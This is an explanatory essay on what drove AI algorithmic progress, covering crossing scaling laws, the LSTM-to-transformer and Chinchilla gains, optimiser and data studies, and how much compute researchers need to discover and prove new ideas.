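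The early history of attention fits MIT FutureTech's view better. In March 1991 Schmidhuber described a network that computes changes to the weights of a second network. Thirty years later he and two colleagues showed that one version of this design does the same calculation as linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. The basic calculation therefore existed long before anyone could have trained a large language model with it. However, as akmaier notes, the transformer of 2017 combined attention with normalisation, information about word positions, a training recipe and matrix shapes that suited the hardware. Researchers also had to develop and test that combination, which fast machines must have made much easier.

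More computing power would therefore have made many ideas arrive earlier, especially those whose benefits appear only in large networks. It would have helped less with backpropagation, because the people who wanted such a method already had computers that could test it.

### Dividing the credit

When an AI result needs hardware, data and technique, we can't work out each one's share of the credit by asking what would be lost without it. Removing any one of the three would remove the whole result, so each would get 100% of the credit, for a total of 300%.

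The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Three inputs can arrive in six orders. The result appears only when the last input arrives, and each input is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. The shares add up to 100%, but they would be equal even if one input had taken fifty years to produce and another an afternoon, so you can't tell from them which input people were waiting for.

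Such shares are more useful when more of one input can make up for less of another. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fits a statistical model to a hundred computer vision systems tested on ImageNet, and uses Shapley values to divide their progress between algorithms, compute and data. It finds that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as a doubling of compute. But these systems come from a period when researchers already had all three inputs, so the finding doesn't apply to 1965, when no affordable amount of computing would have made up for the lack of a rule for training several layers.

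A better-defined question is which extra input would have brought a particular success forward the most. If nothing can replace a missing input, then

date of success = the latest of (date of data, date of technique, date of affordable computing)

Having data, technique or hardware earlier speeds up research only if it was the one holding research back, and only until another becomes the limit. In 1965, backpropagation would have let researchers train small multilayer networks immediately, while a faster computer without it would have helped little. For AlexNet, all three arrived close together. ImageNet and the first evidence that one affordable GPU could train very large networks both came out in 2009, and most of the techniques came between then and 2012. If Li had finished ImageNet in 1999, hardly anyone could have afforded to train a large network on it, and nobody would have had the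 images to make use of cheap 2009-style GPUs if those had appeared that year instead.

The answer also depends on whether earlier access to better hardware would have changed the available data and techniques. Ten more years with cheap GPUs would have given researchers time to find ReLU and good starting weights, and some would probably have looked for more pictures. Li's project wouldn't necessarily have started any sooner, because she was hardly thinking about neural networks when she began it. She needed a web full of photographs and thousands of people online to label them. Cheaper computers for the general public might therefore have brought AlexNet's success forward more than a faster machine for AI researchers would have.

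## Why can a method lose at small scale and win at large scale?

Researchers can have a technique for years without seeing its value, because its advantage may depend on how much compute they use. Karpathy's miniature vision transformer, for example, did worse than LeCun's 1989 network, yet large vision transformers are very good at recognising images. Scaling laws, equations relating a model's error to its training compute, show how this can happen.

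### Two scaling laws that cross

The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with a loss of 5.3 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would have some loss, known as the irreducible loss. The rest tends to fall as a power of the training compute C:

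loss = E + k·C^(−a)

Here E is the irreducible loss, k sets the starting level and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 11% if a is 0.05 and by 13% if a is 0.06.

Suppose method A has a reducible loss of 5·C^(−0.05) and method B has 8·C^(−0.06), where C is compute in FLOP. B has a higher loss at small scale but improves faster as compute grows. Their losses are equal when C^0.01 = 8/5, so C is 1.6^100, or about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 500 times the compute that AlexNet needed.

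B's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute A would need to match B's loss. Setting A's loss at the larger budget equal to B's loss at C gives a gain of (5/8)^20 · C^0.2.

| Compute for B (FLOP) | Reducible loss of A | Reducible loss of B | B's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.629 | 0.665 | 0.33 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.83 |
| 10²² | 0.397 | 0.383 | 2.1 |
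| 10²⁴ | 0.315 | 0.290 | 5.2 |

A laboratory that compared the methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find that A matches B with a third of the compute, and would reasonably drop B. But at 10²⁴ FLOP, B would match A with a fifth of the compute.

The two losses in any row differ by at most 8%, but the curves are so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The flatness also makes the crossing point hard to predict. If B's exponent were 0.058 instead of 0.06, the methods would cross at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a hundred thousand times the compute at the original crossing point.

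### Earlier reversals in language and vision

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft tested four learning methods on choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Most researchers at the time trained such programs on a million words or fewer, but Banko and Brill used up to a billion. All four methods kept improving, but their ranking at a million words was a poor guide to their ranking at a billion. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should perhaps spend more on collecting text and less on refining algorithms.

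Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google reported a related case in machine translation in 2007. They needed a program to judge which word sequences were likely in the target language. Their method, "stupid backoff", looks up how often a word has followed the few words before it. If that sequence never occurred, the program drops the earliest word, looks again and multiplies the score by 0.4. The scores aren't proper probabilities. On small collections of text, stupid backoff produced worse translations than Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method, but the gap narrowed as the collections grew. On the largest, with about two trillion tokens, the team used only stupid backoff because training it took much less computing. Its ability to process more text made it useful, whether or not it could beat Kneser-Ney on the same text.

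Vision transformers are closer to the worked example. A convolutional network is designed to look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, but a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, treats them like words and has to learn most such regularities from data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million images, the vision transformers were more accurate, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

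But convolutional networks may not have reached their limit. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the accuracy reported for vision transformers with similar compute. At least some of the vision transformer's earlier lead at large scale seems to have come from researchers putting more effort and compute into the newer design.

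### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Improvements of this kind could explain a puzzling gain in the efficiency of language models. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated from published results that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving it roughly every nine months. But few of the inventions of those years seem important enough to explain so large a gain.

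In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to find out where the gain came from. Fogelson also helped calculate what Shannon would have had to pay for a modern language model.

The first experiments were ablations, which put an old component back into a modern system to see how much worse it gets. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

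| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each neuron | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and his coauthors reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer, they lost only a factor of 1.33, although they had expected to lose 3.55 based on the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

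Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a total gain of 7.9-fold at this small scale. The team then multiplied this by estimates from other papers for better training data (3-fold), better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts models (2-fold), which use only some of their parameters for each token. That brought the total to 76-fold, still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

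They therefore measured how the gain changes with scale by training LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.089) for the 2017-style one, but only as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent a lot, while improvements made after 2017 barely changed it.

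By these fits, the modern transformer overtakes the LSTM at around 10¹³ FLOP, near the bottom of the tested range. Epoch AI reports a transformer advantage of 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A 2020 experiment by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI suggests one reason the gap grows. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where remembering more text can help.

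### A mistake that was cheap until 2020

The other change that depended strongly on scale corrected how researchers divided compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. Kaplan's group recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

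Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the earlier advice from DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

They calculated the loss under Kaplan's division of the budget, then how little compute the better division would need to reach the same loss. By their equation, the better division saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, because both divisions lead to nearly the same model. It reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

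Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that nobody corrected the mistake sooner because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. If he is right, compute helped determine when the mistake was found. The discovery required no new chip or mathematical method, but there was little to discover at the budgets most researchers had.

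### Two changes and most of the gain

In the version of the paper that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, the total gain by 2023 is 6,930-fold. Improvements that depend on scale contribute a factor of about 2,900, and everything else contributes about 2.4. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the scale-dependent improvements account for close to 90% of the total.

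A later revision lowers the total gain to 3,360-fold but leaves the scale-dependent share almost the same, at 88%. It estimates a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from changes whose value doesn't depend on scale. These figures are for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper gives as the frontier of 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give hardware in ten years.

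An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which old algorithm one chooses for comparison. Gundlach and his coauthors imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. The models' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, which looks like a steady supply of new ideas even though the developer has invented nothing. Their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2, which indicates no progress.

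### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the estimate depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. When they changed this difference by 25% in either direction but held the curves to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding the curve to any measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is much too wide because it includes curves that no longer fit the experiments, but even the first covers a factor of 74.

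The totals of 6,930 and 3,360 both lie well within that range, so neither should count as precise. It is safer to conclude that the gain was much larger at the frontier than in small experiments. The same two changes account for most of the measured gain in all of the team's sensitivity tests.

The LSTM may also have suffered from poor settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and his coauthors found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate but couldn't search every combination of settings at every size, and they say better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. A two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version at every size, so adding a layer didn't help, but other changes might have.

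Finally, the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is uncertain. In a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, a contributor to one such estimate accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Because both totals are uncertain, their rough agreement only weakly confirms either one.

### Optimisers whose advantage seemed to shrink

Recent experiments on optimisers show how much the settings can matter. An optimiser is the rule that turns the corrections from backpropagation into changes to the weights. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP multiply whole tables of corrections by matrices. Their developers typically claimed that these newer optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

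*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Tengyu Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage of the matrix methods over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold on the smallest models to 1.1-fold on the largest. The advantage would disappear at around 3 billion parameters if that trend continued. This is the reverse of the transformer's history, because a researcher with a small budget would overrate the new method rather than overlook it. The paper also found that two optimisers could swap rank late in a training run, as the learning rate fell, so a comparison partway through could pick the wrong one.

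But the speedup may shrink because of the settings rather than the optimisers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used fixed rules to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) as the models got wider. With these rules, Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

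*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speedup of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed kept a speedup of 20 to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. It also reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers had chosen the settings for that comparison by hand.

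Another optimiser, ADANA, gains a larger advantage over AdamW as compute grows, with savings reaching around 40% in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). How ADANA compares with other optimisers also depends on how long training lasts. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), it started behind Muon and SOAP but caught up with Muon, and nearly with SOAP, when models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Muon stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 times as efficient as AdamW over most of the same range.

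The advantage of an optimiser like Muon may therefore shrink, hold steady or grow with scale, depending on the tuning. These gains are all less than twofold, so they don't undermine the conclusion that transformers scale better than LSTMs. But the variation suggests that an exponent from a few small runs may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each method, and Gundlach's whole extrapolation depends on such exponents.

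### Mixture of experts and the role of data

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks Gundlach and colleagues probably understate how much progress depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) focuses on mixture-of-experts models, for which Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain. It cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, so they are better evidence that the gain grows with compute than of how large it is.

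A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* makes a similar objection. By the commenter's reading of another experiment, a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token has a 3-fold gain, but it also needs 3 times as many tokens per active parameter to train efficiently. For a model that uses a thirty-second of its parameters, both figures are 6. A comparison that gives both designs the same amount of text per active parameter would therefore underrate mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling these models may depend on compute, but they only studied methods up to 2023.

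The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues held the training data constant, so they don't measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains much of the progress people credit to algorithms. He compares Qwen3, a recent model trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and quiz questions, with the older Llama 2, which mostly saw ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Qwen3 looks far more efficient partly because its training text resembles the tests.

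Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models with different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

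Patel and Han treat the gains from changing the data and the recipe as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains overlap a great deal when measured in compute. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, although multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and his coauthors had found the same kind of overlap between parts of the transformer.

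The result also contradicts theirs less than it seems to. All the recipes tested by Patel and Han are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change, the switch to transformers. Its largest compute budget is also about where the Chinchilla correction starts to matter. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from poorer text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter data at all. If so, the benefit of better data shrinks with scale while the benefit of better architecture grows, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP favours data.

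Epoch AI's newsletter gives both explanations some weight. Its author doesn't want to rely on one paper that extrapolates so far, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than improvements that need more compute. The author guesses that software progress as a whole is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The first version of Gundlach's paper implied only 2.23-fold a year at around 10²³ FLOP.

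Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from programs that use the chips better and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to see whether his account could fit, not by measuring them, but they show that a large fall in cost is possible with only modest progress in learning algorithms since the transformer. Byrnes also notes that Gundlach's total leaves out methods for handling long texts, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify.

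### Old ideas and growing budgets

These experiments bear on the pacing claim because, if the value of the transformer kept rising with compute, many years of apparent progress in ideas came from applying more compute to an existing idea. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought estimates that better algorithms produced a 21,400-fold total gain between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have produced only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the remaining gain would have come from the single switch to transformers.

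*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier. Over its sample period, the compute used by frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. But it also finds that the compute needed to reach some modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold, which seems to conflict with Gundlach's finding of slow progress at small scale. The two results are hard to compare because this paper uses tests of ability, while Gundlach uses loss on a fixed kind of text. Small models can also do well on such tests by learning from text written by large ones, a method called distillation. The small model then needs little compute of its own, but the large one has to be trained first.

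The date of the transformer's invention gives less support to the pacing claim. If Gundlach's curves are roughly right, an ordinary computer in 1990, doing a million FLOP/s, would have needed almost four months to reach the point where transformers begin to beat LSTMs. A researcher could have tried the design then and seen no advantage. But by the mid-2000s, a good desktop could do 10¹⁵ FLOP in one to three days, enough for a sixfold advantage. Anyone who had thought of the transformer in 2005 and found settings that worked could have measured that advantage at home.

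The resulting model would have had a loss of about 5.4 and could not have written a sensible sentence, so the experiment might have persuaded few people. Still, in the decade or so before 2017, people could have noticed that the transformer was better, even though their computers would have been too slow to show most of its value.

It is also hard to say what researchers would have invented if compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected larger budgets. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories do now. Forethought's 155-fold figure counts only the methods developed while compute was growing, so it may underestimate what researchers would have achieved without that growth.

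## How much computing power does it take to discover a good idea?

A fixed compute budget would slow the arrival of new ideas much less if researchers needed little compute to find them. But someone also has to convince people who already have a method they like that the new idea works, and then build the best system it allows. Discovering an idea, proving it and exploiting it can take vastly different amounts of compute.

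The transformer was very cheap to find. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train all the models for their 2017 paper, which would cost about $42 at the H100 rental price MIT FutureTech used for Shannon's language model. That was also enough to prove the idea to translation researchers, because the transformer beat the best translation systems of the time. Researchers needed models such as GPT-3 to show that the same design could handle a wide range of language tasks. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, or $330,000 at the same price. Using the design in a 2026 model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP and $105 million, 2.5 million times the cost of finding it.

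The claim that computing power set the pace of AI ideas depends mostly on how much compute it takes to find an idea and show that it works. If researchers lack only the compute to exploit an idea, its best products come late, but other researchers can already build on it.

### The cost of thirty-six innovations

Peter Barnett, who works on AI governance, estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He included only methods that developers had used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors.

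For each innovation, he calculated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, which can matter more than the number of operations. For example, a new way of splitting a model across hundreds of GPUs gives the same answers as the old way, so researchers can check it in a few training steps, but they need hundreds of GPUs to do so. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

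| Innovation | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which avoids storing the same numbers on every GPU | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P, which combines three ways of splitting up training | 2021 | negligible | 479 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | – |
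| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | – |

Barnett estimates that, among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount needed grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computing power that chips provided per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have spent more.

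He then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute, which some people propose to control dangerous AI. Either a cap at GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But the two caps would have ruled out partly different innovations, and by his figures only 12 to 14 of the 36 fit within both. He also has chip speeds for only 23 innovations, and ten of the other 13 used over 10²² FLOP. Researchers with eight H100s could still have repeated the Chinchilla experiments, but it would have taken just over a year.

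Recent innovations also used much more compute than earlier ones. All eight from 2024 used more than it took to train GPT-2, and seven used more than 30 times as much. They may not have needed so much, since researchers at large companies had little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a compute cap these researchers would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

### Failures and ideas nobody tried

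Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the failures that came before them. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed first authors of papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Their results give some idea of how common unreported work is. For 140 papers that stated a number of GPUs, 46% of the first authors said they had used more, and 15% said they had used fewer. Some respondents suggested that the extra GPUs had gone to experiments they left out of the paper.

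Including such failures might not change Barnett's result much, because the amounts of compute he found range over five orders of magnitude. If counting failed attempts multiplied the compute for every innovation by ten, about 15 of the 36 would still fit within GPT-2's training compute, down from about 20. He also counted only the first paper on each innovation, which often leaves out the larger runs that later proved it, so his catalogue mainly records the compute used to find ideas.

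Barnett's list includes many useful ideas that took little compute to find, but it can't show how many others researchers missed because finding them would have taken too much. It also leaves out ideas that GPUs run badly, since Meta and DeepSeek would have had little reason to use them.

### Two GPUs for AlexNet

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers and a co-founder of OpenAI, goes further than Barnett. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that compute did hold back research in the 1990s, because people with good ideas could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks this is no longer true. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he said were equivalent to about two of today's. He argued that more compute still helps a company build the best system, but researchers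 don't obviously need much more to prove a new idea.

Barnett correctly notes that the transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight GPUs. If anything, he overstates the hardware's power, since even 64 of those GPUs would have had a lower peak speed than a single H100.

Sutskever has a stake in this argument. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their research compute among many more projects. But at MIT FutureTech's price, $5 billion would pay for about 12,000 projects the size of the most expensive one in Barnett's catalogue, so OpenAI was probably running either a great many experiments or much larger ones than researchers usually publish.

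Patel also objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had shown that it worked at larger and larger scales. He asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which one was the next transformer. Sutskever accepted this history but said that proving a different kind of idea doesn't require the very largest scale.

The two changes that account for most of Gundlach's efficiency gain give his argument mixed support. The transformer fits it well, since it took little compute to find and already had about a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The Chinchilla correction doesn't fit well, because it took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer paper and corrected a mistake that hardly mattered in small runs.

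DeepSeek-V3 falls in between. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta spent 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. The paper partly credits ideas such as mixture of experts and a more compact form of attention, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. By Barnett's estimates, the published experiments behind DeepSeek's own five innovations took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 380,000 hours on one H100. That is small compared with the 28 million hours separating the two models, but over 13,000 times the compute used for the transformer paper. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

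Most of these later innovations refine the transformer. In a small run, a slight improvement is easy to mistake for luck or well-chosen settings, while a very large one stands out. So Sutskever's argument is most plausible for an idea with a large advantage at every scale, which may be the kind he is looking for.

He also said the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 model didn't take the most compute in the world. But that method rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so it works only on a model that already gets some of them right, and training that model first also took compute.

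### Can small runs pick the winner?

If small experiments are reliable, a company could answer Patel's question about fifty ideas cheaply. Testing all fifty at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost over $5 billion. The company could instead test them all at 10²⁰ FLOP, then run the best ten at 10²², the best three at 10²⁴ and the best one at 10²⁶. This would cost about $108 million, with all but $3.3 million going to the final run. But it works only if the best idea ranks in the top ten at a millionth of the full scale, and a method whose advantage grows with compute may rank lower than that in such small tests.

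In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which text is best for training larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, and ranked the collections by how well the largest models did on ten multiple-choice tests. They then checked whether the smaller models' results gave the same winner in each of the 300 possible pairs of collections. Results from models with 150 million parameters did so about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took around 2% of the compute used for the largest models.

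The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes. None did better than ranking the collections at one small size with the same compute. In principle, a scaling law can predict that a collection will start behind and then overtake another, which a single ranking cannot do. The fitted trends often crossed, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some collections, the results of repeated runs with different random starting weights and text order had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

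Choosing a better measure helped more. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem no matter what text it trained on, so its score is useless for comparing texts. But the probability it gives to the right answer can still differ from text to text. Using that probability, the team could predict from small models which text would give the better large model with about 80% accuracy on two programming tests, up from little better than chance. The change of measure did not help with two mathematics tests.

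Small runs can also mislead because of their settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a text collection with a version that had been more strictly deduplicated. The original gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Each version has its own best learning rate, so testing both with the same settings can unfairly favor one.

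They explain this with an approximation for a single training step, in which the benefit is proportional to the learning rate η and a side effect is proportional to η². Suppose one step lowers the loss by 3η − 4,000η² with text A and by 2η − 1,000η² with text B. A is better when η is below 1/3,000, and B is better above that. At a very low learning rate, the squared term hardly matters. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model at a rate at least 30 times lower than usual, its results put 23 text collections in almost the same order as those of separately tuned billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). They tested this method only for choosing text, not for comparing network designs or optimisers.

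Comparing designs requires good settings at every size, and tuning a large model directly takes a lot of computing power. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI found a way to carry settings over from a small model to a large one. If a training step moves each of a neuron's n weights by η in the helpful direction, the neuron's total moves by an amount proportional to nη. The same learning rate therefore has about 16 times the effect in a layer 16 times wider, and dividing the rate by 16 cancels this out. With this rule and similar ones for other settings, the team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the results to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computing power as training the large model.

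Such methods remove one source of error, but they don't guarantee that a ranking will hold at larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes both successes and failures. One team accurately predicted how a model with 67 billion parameters would perform from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. Other teams found that their scaling laws held only while the mix of training text stayed the same. Researchers also can't study an ability in small models if it appears only in larger ones. König and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from small runs alone whether results will hold at large scale, so they have to check with larger runs.

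Such checks are expensive even at modest sizes. The experiments in *DataDecide* took 820,000 H100 hours, or about $1.2 million at $1.50 an hour. The 80% accuracy applies to only about a 50-fold increase in compute, from 150 million parameters to a billion, while the company with fifty ideas would be relying on a millionfold increase. Runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute were enough to predict the results on some tests, but other tests were hard to predict at any size.

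### What four GPUs can do

University researchers are usually limited to small runs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on foundation models. Australian universities had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

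Four GPUs are enough to find many ideas. Four A100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 123 days, the median project length in the survey by Hao and colleagues, would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would cover the published experiments for 12 of the 27 innovations in Barnett's catalogue that needed more than negligible compute, leaving out two methods for splitting work across many chips. But it would cover only one of the eight from 2024. Barnett attributes seven of the 36 innovations to academic researchers, including byte-pair encoding, AdamW and FlashAttention.

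Academics can also train larger models than people often assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *$100K or 100 Days* that, with settings chosen for speed, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days. A university group could therefore train such a model, but fifty attempts on the same four GPUs would take about two and a half years.

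More compute doesn't reliably lead to more influential papers. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, though the correlation with total computing speed was stronger. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. But citations are a poor measure of whether an idea works at large scale, and groups with more chips often have other advantages.

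Proving an idea at large scale is mostly up to companies. They produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from universities. An academic whose idea works in small runs can hope that a company will test it further. If an idea looks worse until the runs become large, a company probably won't test it.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If small experiments are informative enough, a laboratory could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring people to design experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible, because they wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could greatly speed up progress without more chips.

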